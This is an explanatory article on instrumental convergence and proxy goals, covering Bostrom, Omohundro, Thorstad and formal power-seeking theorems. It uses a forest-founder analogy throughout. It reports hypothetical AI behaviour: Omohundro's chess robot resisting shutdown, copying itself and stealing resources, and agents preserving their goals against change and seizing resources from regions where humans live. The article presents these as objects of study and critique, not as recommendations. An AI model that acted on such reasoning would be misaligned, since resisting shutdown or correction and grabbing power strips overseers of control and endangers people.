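# Instrumental convergence and proxy goals when long-run outcomes cannot be tracked

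## What are final goals, means and proxies?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue many of the same means, such as money and influence. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to bring something about, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use the thesis to guess how an agent will behave when they know little about what it ultimately wants. When a goal is so distant that an agent cannot track how its actions affect the outcome, the agent may keep collecting the means and measure its progress by how much it has collected.

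Suppose a founder wants a forest to stand on a particular hillside in 200 years. She will die long before then, and nobody can tell her which of this year's choices will determine whether it does. So she works on nearer goals, like raising money, making allies among the landowners and on the local council, and learning forestry.

The standing forest is her *final goal*, something she values for its own sake. Philosophers speak of intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes as the value a thing has "in itself". Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call final goals terminal goals. Money, allies and forestry are *instrumental goals*, which she pursues because they help with a further goal. One instrumental goal can serve another, in a chain of several steps. In the *Introduction* to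 their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a man's breakfast, in which he walks to the cupboard to fetch the cereal, picks up a spoon to eat it with, and eats for nourishment.

A *convergent instrumental goal* is an instrumental goal that is useful for a very wide range of final goals. Money, for example, would help the founder just as much if she wanted a hospital or a chess school, but skill at thinning young oaks would not.

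Suppose that after ten years she cannot tell whether the forest has become more likely, but she knows that her endowment has doubled. She begins to rank her options by how much they would add to it. The endowment is now a *proxy*, a quantity she uses to choose or judge actions in place of the goal it should serve. Decision analysts call this a proxy attribute, which Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987) define in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* as "an indirect measure of an ultimate decision objective". If she also tries to make the endowment grow, rather than only using it to measure progress, it is a *proxy goal*, whether or not she still has the forest in mind.

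Something can be a proxy, a means, or both. The number of woodpeckers nesting on the hillside might be a usable proxy for how the trees are doing, even if woodpeckers don't help the forest survive. The endowment is both a means and a proxy, which causes most of the difficulty.

### Why a far-off outcome can be hard to track

Sometimes nobody can predict the outcome. The International Oak Society gives the example of European rulers who ran short of timber for their navies. Large warships needed oaks about 200 years old, and each ship in the Danish fleet had taken some 2,000 trees on average. After the British seized that fleet in 1807, the Danish regent banned the felling of oaks and began planting acorns to grow timber for a new navy. Sweden planted about 300,000 oaks on the island of Visingsö in the 1830s. The trees grew well, but by the time they matured, shipyards were building in steel.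 Danish navy oak has since been used for 150 chairs and for the bridges that lead to Copenhagen's opera house. The planters knew how to grow oaks, but they had no way of knowing what a warship would be made of two centuries later.

In other cases the outcome can be measured, but only after the decision has to be made. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at online platforms, drawing on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The standard problem is to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users over six months, given seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits. Waiting six months would give the answer, but typical experiments last between three days and three months. A platform with more than ten million monthly users runs at least 10,000 of them a year,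 so platforms have to decide using short-run evidence.

Sigerson and colleagues distinguish a *proxy metric* from a *surrogate index*. A proxy metric is a single short-run measurement that may be informative about long-run effects. A surrogate index is a prediction of the long-run outcome, which analysts build from one or more proxy metrics and other facts about the users. In the founder's case, the share of seedlings alive after the first winter would be a proxy metric. A formula that estimated the chance of a standing forest from seedling survival, soil and rainfall would be a surrogate index.

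An agent can also have all the facts and still be unable to work out a plan because doing so takes too much computation. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of Rubik's cube, which a person may be unable to solve despite knowing exactly how it works. Suppose the founder knew precisely how each of five tree species would grow on every plot, next to every possible neighbour. With twenty plots, there are 5²⁰ ways to plant the hillside, or about 95 trillion, not counting the choice of what to plant in which year. Her knowledge determines the best plan, but she cannot find it by checking the candidates one at a time.

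The founder probably has all of these problems at once, but distinguishing them is useful because they need different remedies. Better climate science would help her predict, a longer life would let her get the feedback, and a faster computer would help with the search.

### Three ways of relating to a means

The founder can stand in quite different relations to her endowment, and her accounts might look identical under all of them.

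She can raise money for the sake of the forest. Raising money is then an instrumental goal in the ordinary sense, and she will drop that goal once it stops helping. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will*, an essay on the motivation of advanced AI, that an intelligent agent will routinely want to change its subgoals as it learns more.

She can measure her success by the size of the endowment and judge each proposal by whether it adds to the fund or drains it. She hasn't forgotten the forest, but she doesn't consider it from week to week. This saves a lot of thought, but it also allows *drift*, a growing gap between success on the proxy and success on the goal it should serve.

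Or she can value the endowment for itself, and want a large fund even if the hillside is bare. The money has then become a final goal for her. Somebody who remembers what the fund was for could also correctly call it a proxy goal.

The three cases differ in what she would do if fire threatened the young trees and a firebreak would save them but use up the entire endowment. If she has the forest in mind, she pays for the firebreak. If she is going by her score, she refuses at first, but she has a reason to set the score aside once a friend points out what is at stake. If she now values only the endowment, she refuses, and nothing her friend could say about the trees would give her a reason to reconsider.

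Without an offer like that, behaviour is a poor guide to whether someone wants a thing for itself or as a means. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learns what Alice likes by watching her choices. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, which could mean that she enjoys vegetables more, or that she dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

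Much confusion about instrumental goals comes from mixing up these relations. "The foundation wants money" is true of the founder in every version of the story. A proof that money is useful for growing forests does not show that the fund's balance is a good score to guide a forester's decisions, and certainly not that any forester has come to value money for its own sake. The opposite mistake is to see an agent pile up resources and conclude that it must value them for themselves.

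### Utility, reward and value

Decision theory represents a final goal as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The *expected utility* of a plan is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the founder can plant 100 hectares at once and leave nothing for wardens, which gives a 10% chance that the whole forest survives, or plant 40 hectares and endow the wardens, which gives a 50% chance. If either plan fails, no forest survives. If her utility is the number of hectares standing in 200 years, the plans score 10 and 20, and she should pay for wardens. If she cares so much about grandeur that her utility is the square of the number of hectares, the same plans with the same odds score 1,000 and 800, and she should choose the larger planting.

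That calculation treats two centuries as a single bet. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring good results, breaks the problem into steps. The *state* is the situation at a given step, here the area under trees, the balance of the fund and the mood of the council. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities for several actions, to each state, such as "plant if the fund exceeds a million, otherwise raise money". The *reward* is the number that scores a state or action when it occurs. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy.

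For the founder, the natural reward is zero every year until the last, and then 1 if the forest stands. A full endowment in year ten therefore earns a reward of zero, but its value may be high because of what tends to follow from it. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, because values are predictions of rewards. Yet agents have to make their decisions using values, which are much harder to determine than rewards. The founder can observe this year's reward, but she cannot work out the value of this year's state.

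*Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which a square's value differs from its immediate reward. An agent moves at random on a grid of 25 squares and loses a point each time it bumps into the edge. Leaving square A in any direction earns 10 points but sends the agent to a spot where it is likely to hit the edge. Leaving square B earns 5 points and sends it somewhere better. If a reward shrinks by a tenth for each step of delay, the value of A is 8.8, which is less than its immediate reward, and the value of B is 5.3, which is more.

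This describes more precisely what it is to treat a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function conflates reward and value when it gives a state a high score because of the good things that usually follow it, even if nothing good happens in the state itself. Paying the founder's successor a bonus for every year the endowment grows would deliberately reward a means as if it were an end.

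### Caring about the future and seeing it

The shrinking by a tenth in the grid world is an example of a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much an agent cares about later rewards compared with earlier ones. The usual symbol is γ (Sutton and Barto call it the discount rate). The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With yearly steps, a reward in the 200th year counts for about 82% of an immediate one if γ is 0.999 and about 14% if γ is 0.99. If γ is 0.9 it counts for less than a billionth, and the forest might as well not exist. Sutton and Barto describe an agent with γ = 0 as "myopic" and say that agents grow more farsighted as γ approaches 1.

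The eyesight metaphor is slightly misleading, because γ describes only what the agent cares about, not how far ahead it can see. The *planning horizon* is the number of steps ahead for which an agent can work out the consequences of its actions. A chess player who cares only about the result gets a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every position along the way, with no discounting. But that player may be able to calculate only half a dozen moves ahead.

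An agent can also foresee an outcome and not care about it. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a hedonist who plans his life carefully but is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday, even when he sees it coming. Bostrom argues that such a man could have impeccable "instrumental rationality", meaning skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, because his oddity lies in his preferences. A low discount factor is less eccentric, but it is a preference in the same sense.

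The founder has a discount factor close to 1 and a planning horizon of a few years. A speculator with a perfect 200-year forecast who cared only about the next quarter would have a low discount factor and a long planning horizon. Both might spend this year raising money, and a stranger could easily take them for the same sort of person. But if the founder had the speculator's forecast, she would change her plans immediately. The distinction also matters for the mathematics. An optimal policy is by definition the best one available for a given discount factor γ, so an agent that always finds it has unlimited foresight, however little it cares about the future.

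The first question is whether the same means serve very different final goals. If they don't, there is no reason to expect agents with different goals to settle on the same proxies. The next questions are why an agent with a short planning horizon would rely on those means, how well they work as proxies for the distant result, and what happens when the agent starts to value them for their own sake.

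## What does the instrumental convergence argument claim?

The idea that very different goals call for the same means is much older than computers. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes attributed to all mankind a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He thought the cause was not always greed, because even a man who would be content with moderate power cannot secure what he has without acquiring more. John Rawls used a related idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it or what they would want from life. To choose, they need to know of some things they will want anyway. Rawls called these primary goods, and they include rights, opportunities, income and wealth, which are normally useful whatever a person's plan of life.

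Hobbes and Rawls were writing about human beings, who need food and live among rivals. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes a similar claim about advanced AI systems. It argues that such systems, whatever their design, will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of his talk on the subject, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and to steal resources, since nothing in its goal counts against theft.

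Bostrom named the thesis and gave it the wording that philosophers now usually quote. In his version, achieving any of several instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, since not filing causes trouble that would interfere with almost any other goal, but we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to do it.

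### Five means and the reasons for them

Bostrom's list begins with *self-preservation*. An agent with a goal that lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists then. This gives it a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. The founder, who cannot live for 200 years, has the same kind of reason to set up a foundation that can last that long.

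An agent is also more likely to work towards its present final goal later if it still has that goal, so it has a reason to *keep its goals* as they are. The founder might write the forest into the foundation's charter, so that later trustees cannot turn the hillside into a golf course. Bostrom considers keeping goals more basic than survival for software agents, which can copy themselves or switch bodies. He allows exceptions. An agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trust it in a bargain, or delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. Omohundro adds the case of a machine whose utility is the length of time that its stored utility function equals zero. That machine would do best to overwrite the function with zero.

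*Cognitive enhancement* is on the list because better reasoning and more information tend to improve an agent's decisions, whatever its goals. But the improvement has to be worth the resources it takes. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it has little further use for. Similarly, an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence.

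*Better technology* means more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values, so what counts as better depends on the agent. Mechanical looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who opposed them may have had good instrumental reasons for doing so, because the looms threatened to make their skills worthless.

The last item is *resources*. With good enough technology, matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any goal, and Bostrom argues that even a modest goal may set no limit on how much an agent acquires. For example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to keep checking the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if acquiring resources has no downside and the agent has no better use for its time, it never has a reason to stop. Bostrom accepts that agents without an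 easy way to acquire resources, or with competitors of similar strength, may find further acquisition not worthwhile.

Researchers often group the instrumental goals on this list under the term "power". Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that survival, resources, information and better reasoning all increase an agent's power to achieve its goals. Joe Carlsmith, whom Tarsney quotes, calls power useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Defining power this broadly makes the claim easier to accept but less informative. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent could want to save the whales and therefore seek power, in the sense of being well placed to achieve its goals.

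Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, offers a rough test for what counts as a "wide range" of goals. The test covers all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that would work as utility functions an agent could feasibly use. A type of strategy is convergent if, for at least 90% of these programs, the best plan the agent could find is of that type. The entry relies on an intuitive guess about how the count would come out, and later researchers have tried to replace such guesses with theorems.

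To pass this test, a means has to be part of the best plan, not merely useful. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco would get you there, but it is not the best plan if another seller has a ticket for $400. "Acquire resources" is general enough to have a good chance of passing, while "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" probably fails. There can be exceptions however large the majority of goals a means serves. Someone who treasures a particular oak will not cut it down, even if using it for timber is part of the best plan for most other goals.

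### From usefulness to disempowerment

People who worry about AI need more than a list of useful things. Their argument, with its steps written out, goes roughly like this:

1. Certain means, such as survival and resources, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals.
2. Advanced agents will recognise this.
3. Agents that recognise it will usually pursue those means, because nothing else they care about outweighs the benefit.
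4. So a wide range of advanced agents will pursue those means.
5. For many of these agents more is always better, and neither the harm to people nor anything else gives them enough reason to stop.
6. So a wide range of advanced agents will pursue the means to a degree that, if they succeed, permanently disempowers humanity.

Thorstad calls the first claim Goal Realization, the fourth Goal Pursuit and the sixth Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He thinks Bostrom's wording moves too quickly from the claim that a goal is useful to the claim that agents will pursue it, and that neither claim is enough to support fears of catastrophe.

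He illustrates the gaps with his own attitude to money. Money would help with many of his goals, and he pursues it in the sense that he hopes to collect his salary every month. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek to rule the world, and most would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed. So we can infer little from the usefulness of money about how far a particular person will go to get it. That also depends on what else the person cares about, and the convergence argument was attractive because it seemed to work without that knowledge.

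The steps above form part of a larger argument by Carlsmith, which Thorstad restates as six claims about the period up to 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned agents will seek power in high-impact ways; (5) this problem will grow until humanity as a whole is powerless; and (6) this will be an existential catastrophe, roughly, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect misaligned agents to seek power (claim 4). It is also a reason to expect alignment to be hard (claim 3), because it is difficult to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable.

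Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. It is meant to counter the hope that a very intelligent agent would see that disempowering people is wrong. Intelligence here means only instrumental rationality, so a highly intelligent system could want only to calculate the digits of pi. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might override them.

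The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and by itself it doesn't establish which ones developers are likely to build. Tarsney notes that the argument therefore also needs the claim that it is hard to give an agent the right goals, or at least hard to be sure of having done so before deploying it.

The argument also depends on how wrong an agent's goals are. Thorstad observes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but that this flaw alone would hardly lead it to seize power. The argument needs agents that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that want something else so much that it outweighs the loss. Thorstad doubts that training would go so wrong in systems that understand morality well. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure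 cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the objection, but it is weaker evidence about how a model would act over a long task with real power at stake. If the orthogonality thesis is right, an agent could understand morality perfectly well and not care about it.

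### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Goal preservation is a disputed item on Bostrom's list. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual reasoning, which is that an agent bent on maximising a utility function will never choose an act that it predicts would change that function. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) disagree in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, which is choosing suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis is only about means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a means that its own goals require, because any failure to pursue the abandoned goal comes only after the agent has stopped having it.

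One critic, in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, tested this on a simplified version of an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, but she doesn't press it. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, which is not irrational because she no longer wants it blue. The critic says she made her mistake on the first day, when she still wanted a blue wall and passed up something she needed to get one.

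Southan, Ward and Semler had anticipated this reply. They hold that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal, as long as it will no longer have the goal when it fails. The critic answers that skipping a necessary means is itself irrational, so the agent is already irrational before it fails.

Other commenters thought the disagreement was about how an agent scores the future. Imagine a machine that makes ten paperclips a day and values each at one point. Tonight it could switch its goal to cakes, and it would then make ten cakes a day and value each at one point. Let V₀ be its current utility function, Vₜ its utility function on day t, and sₜ the state of the world on that day. If the machine maximises the expected sum of V₀(sₜ), it scores every day by its present goal. Over two days, it keeps that goal because keeping it scores 20 and switching scores 10. If it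 maximises the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ), it scores each day by the goal it will have on that day. Both plans then score 20, and if cakes were easier to make than paperclips, the machine would switch.

Southan says the paper claims only that abandoning a goal is not instrumentally irrational, and denies that it depends on the second way of scoring or on a short-sighted agent. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons.

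Whether an agent will protect its goals seems to depend mostly on which goals it uses to judge outcomes. Decision theory normally assumes that agents judge outcomes by the utility function they have when they choose, which gives them a reason to protect it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a bias towards keeping one's desires even when those desires are selected at random. But an agent need not judge its whole future by its present goals, and people don't always do so. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake later, although they may not like children now. The founder could similarly come to value her endowment for its own sake. If she guards her final goal, she has a reason to avoid that change, but this helps her only if she sees it coming.

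### One goal or many

Several critics suspect that the argument works best for agents with a single goal. Thorstad, for example, would not rob a bank, because money is not all he cares about. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios tend to feature a "unitary optimizer", an agent with one overriding goal that determines all its instrumental goals. Agents with several goals have to make trade-offs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that if survival serves one of an agent's goals, it doesn't follow that survival serves its whole set of final goals.

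Omohundro would answer that conflicting goals can be combined. A robot that wants to play both chess and checkers has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other, and a utility function records that decision. An agent whose preferences cannot be represented by a utility function risks wasting its resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel. Omohundro cites a theorem that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility or be vulnerable to such losses. He expects a self-improving AI to inspect itself and remove these weaknesses, if doing so does not take too many resources.

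That last step is doubtful. Thorstad, citing the philosopher Adam Bales, notes that advanced AI may not be well described as maximising expected utility. Tarsney assumes in his formal work that it is, but he calls the assumption substantive and doubts that the threat of exploitation justifies it. Bostrom makes a related point about incoherent beliefs. A clever bookmaker could exploit an agent that holds them, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmakers, or that never bets, has little to lose by keeping them.

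Even if an agent has a combined utility function, the critics' main point still holds. Suppose the founder's utility is the number of hectares of forest minus twice the number of families she evicts. Seizing land that would add ten hectares and evict eight families would lower her utility by six, even though the land is still useful for growing trees. If she counted each family once instead of twice, the same seizure would raise her utility by two. She would want empty land in both cases, but whether she takes land by force depends on how much she cares about the families, which the convergence thesis doesn't specify.

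Sharadin (2025), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions an earlier step in the argument, the idea that a means "promotes" a goal. Some philosophers explain promotion in terms of probability and others in terms of fit, and Sharadin argues that neither kind of account supports a dangerous form of convergence. One difficulty for the probability view is deciding what to compare the means with. A $20,000 ticket to San Francisco makes you more likely to get there than staying at home would, but no more likely than a $400 ticket does.

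### Seeing what the means are for

The standard argument applies to agents that can see how a means serves their end. Bostrom says that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, so he concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence. Omohundro requires less of an agent, but his systems still need "at least some ability to model the future effects" of their actions. Arbital gives the example that a program will not automatically seek computing power unless it understands that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more of its goals with more resources.

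*Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) argues that an AI whose internal model of the world was unlike a human's might not pursue any familiar type of power, and might discover types that nobody has thought of. So to get from a final goal to Bostrom's list, an agent needs both intelligence and a model of the world in which the items on the list look useful.

Arbital does describe a way a system could come to keep acquiring computing power without understanding what it is for. Programmers give the system more computing power, its performance improves, and training reinforces whatever behaviour was connected with the change. This explanation relies on the system's history, unlike the reasons on Bostrom's list.

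The founder is in between. She can see that money will pay for seedlings next spring, but she cannot tell whether this year's fundraising makes a forest in 200 years more likely. The second premise, that agents recognise which means serve their goals, is therefore only partly true of her, and the standard argument does not yet explain why she should keep raising money.

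## Can it be proved that most goals favour power?

Most attempts at a proof build on a simple calculation. An agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to outcome A, and the second leads to a free choice between outcomes B and C. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we treat its utilities for the three outcomes as random draws that favour none of them, and we ignore ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The first door is better only if A is the favourite, so the second is better with probability 2/3. If the second door leads to a choice among n outcomes, the probability is n/(n+1), or about 91% for ten outcomes.

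This assumes that the agent loses nothing by using the door that leads to a choice. Suppose the utilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and using that door reduces the agent's utility by a fixed amount. With two outcomes behind it, each door is equally likely to be better when the reduction is about 0.17. With ten outcomes, the reduction can rise to about 0.41 before the doors are equally likely to be better.

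The probabilities also describe our ignorance rather than anything in the agent. Suppose the founder has to choose between two plots of land. One plot's deed permits only a forest, and the other's permits an orchard or a golf course. A stranger who knew nothing about her should bet two to one on the plot with more uses, even though she would always choose the forest plot.

### Counting reward functions

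*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems of this kind for reinforcement learning. The theorems apply to Markov decision processes with finitely many states, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has its own reward.

The running example is like a corridor with three exits. One exit switches the agent off permanently. The other two lead to a left room and a right room, and an agent that enters either room can't return to the corridor. Each room has two spots. In the right room, the agent can stay at either spot indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay at the lower spot, but if it visits the upper one, it must then go back down.

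Turner and colleagues describe an option by its visit distribution, a list of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less according to the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, an agent that switches itself off immediately makes one visit to the corridor and nine discounted visits to the off state (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on). The value of a policy is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward. An agent has more options in one state than in another if more visit distributions are available from the first.

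They then define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward at s, and V\*(s, γ) is the value of s under the best possible policy. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probabilities. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already at s and can't change that reward. The fraction in front turns the remaining total into an average per step. Roughly, a state has high power if an agent that starts there can do well at many different goals.

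Suppose every state's reward is an independent draw from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The off state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets the same reward forever and its expected value is 1/2. A spot in the right room has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. The lower spot in the left room has a power of about 0.59 if γ is 0.9. The right room's 2/3 is an expected reward and the 2/3 for the doors was a probability, but they are equal because the chance that a further uniform draw falls below a given number between 0 and 1 is that number.

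These figures depend on which reward functions we think likely. If we were sure that the agent got its reward only for being off, the off state would have the most power. To avoid relying on such guesses, Turner and colleagues compare whole families of reward functions. Each family contains every relabelling of one reward function, meaning every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, in every family, at least as many relabellings favour the first as favour the second. They apply the same definition to probability distributions over reward functions.

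Two of their theorems hold for every discount factor. Both involve one state's options containing a copy of another's, which means that swapping the names of some pairs of states would turn the second state's options into part of the first's. The right room contains a copy of the left room in this sense. According to the first theorem, a state whose options contain a copy of another state's options has at least as much power as that state for most reward functions. The second theorem applies to actions that lead into separate parts of the environment that the agent can't reach in any other way. If the options after going right contain a copy of the options after going left, then going right is optimal for at least as many relabellings as going left.

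The proof swaps the rewards of the states on the left with those of their counterparts on the right. If a reward function makes left better than right, the swapped one makes right better than left. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so within a family, the reward functions that make left better can't outnumber those that make right better.

Their result about shutdown applies to very patient agents, which care only about their long-run average reward and therefore about where they end up. In the corridor example, such an agent could end up in the off state, at the lower spot on the left, or at either spot on the right. If no two rewards are equal, being off is the best of these for at most a quarter of the relabellings. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends up at a single game-over screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands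 of other endings. Most reward functions on Pac-Man's states therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, although few of them resemble the game's score.

An action that leads to more power can still be suboptimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Similarly, a large airport serves more cities than a small one, but most travellers in a town may be better off with the small one if it serves the places they want to go.

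### Taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, had earlier modelled resources directly, in a universe divided into regions. The agent's actions in a region can consume or produce resources, and it can use resources gained in one region for actions in another. Its total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state.

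Suppose an agent doesn't care at all about a region, but can act there in a way that replaces any resources it uses and yields some extra, using only resources that its best plan leaves idle. Then at least one optimal plan includes taking resources from that region. If the extra resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources, every optimal plan includes taking them. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

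They illustrate this with a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt out. The agent gains one unit of energy by burning a bit and uses one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to a region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all the bits there or all but one. If it cares about the region, it burns the 0s or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one 0.

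Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask the reader to imagine that humans live in the region the agent doesn't care about. The agent would trade with them only if it gained more by trading than by taking things by force. The theorems generalize the founder's arithmetic about evicting families for land, where the result depended on how much each family counted. They show what happens when concern for the region is small compared with the gain, but not how much concern a real agent would have.

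### Agents that don't optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument still applies to agents that don't maximise anything, so building such agents would not avoid the problem. In one example, a game of Pac-Man has three possible endings, in which the player runs into a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. The endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible assignments. A maximiser avoids the ghost in four of the six, and so does an agent that always tries to bring about the ending with the lowest utility.

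A satisficer accepts any outcome that is good enough. Suppose one chooses at random among the endings with a utility of at least 3. In the two cases where the ghost is worth 0, it always picks a fruit. In the other four, it is equally likely to pick the ghost or the one acceptable fruit. It is therefore never more likely to pick the ghost than a fruit, and its chance of getting a fruit, averaged over the six cases, is again 2/3.

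These agents all make *retargetable* decisions. A decision procedure takes a setting as input, such as a utility function. Suppose that for every setting that makes it choose from a set A, there are n relabelled settings that make it choose from a set B instead, and that no two of the original settings share any of these relabelled ones. Then in every family, at least n times as many settings make it choose from B as from A. A procedure that runs into the ghost whatever its setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

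This result is weak because it applies so broadly. Any procedure that considers only utilities must treat the three endings alike when averaged over all the orderings, so it chooses each ending a third of the time. Even an agent that picks an ending at random, without regard to utility, tends to seek power by this definition. The theorem therefore holds even for agents that don't understand what power is for, and a tendency of this kind is no evidence that an agent does understand it.

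The answer also depends a lot on what the rewards attach to. Turner and Tadepalli discuss another video game, Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has five possible first moves. Suppose four of them are fatal. If rewards attach to the moves themselves, most reward functions favour a fatal one. But if they attach to where the player is much later, most favour survival, because a living player can reach many more places.

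### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney wanted results that didn't assume a reward at every step or a particular kind of environment. His agents face a decision tree, a branching diagram in which some forks are choices, others are chance events, and every path ends in a final outcome. Following a strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, meaning a probability for each outcome. The important feature of a position in the tree is the set of lotteries the agent can obtain from there.

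A *random agent* maximises expected utility, breaks ties at random, and has utilities drawn from some probability distribution. Tarsney requires only that this distribution treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of utilities, and gives zero probability to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He calls a ranking of positions *weakly convergent* if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one. The ranking is *strictly convergent* if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and *absolutely convergent* if it always does so with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution that meets the requirements.

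He then considers four ways in which one position could give an agent more power than another:

| Sense of power | When position X gives more power than position Y | Convergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie inside X's set and away from its edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
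| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

In the inclusion case, an agent at X can copy anything it could do at Y, so X is never worse. To show that X is sometimes better, the proof takes a lottery that X offers and Y doesn't. Agents can randomise between strategies, so Y's set of lotteries is convex, meaning that any mixture of lotteries in the set is also in the set. By a standard theorem of geometry, some utility function therefore ranks the chosen lottery above everything in Y's set, and small changes to that function don't alter the ranking. The distribution rules out no pattern of utilities, so there is a positive probability that the agent's utilities fall in this range and it strictly prefers X. In all other cases it prefers X or is indifferent, and when it is indifferent it picks each position half the time. Overall, it is more likely to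 choose X.

The argument from interiority is shorter. X's set extends in every direction beyond the best lottery that Y offers. An agent that isn't indifferent to everything can therefore do better at X by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

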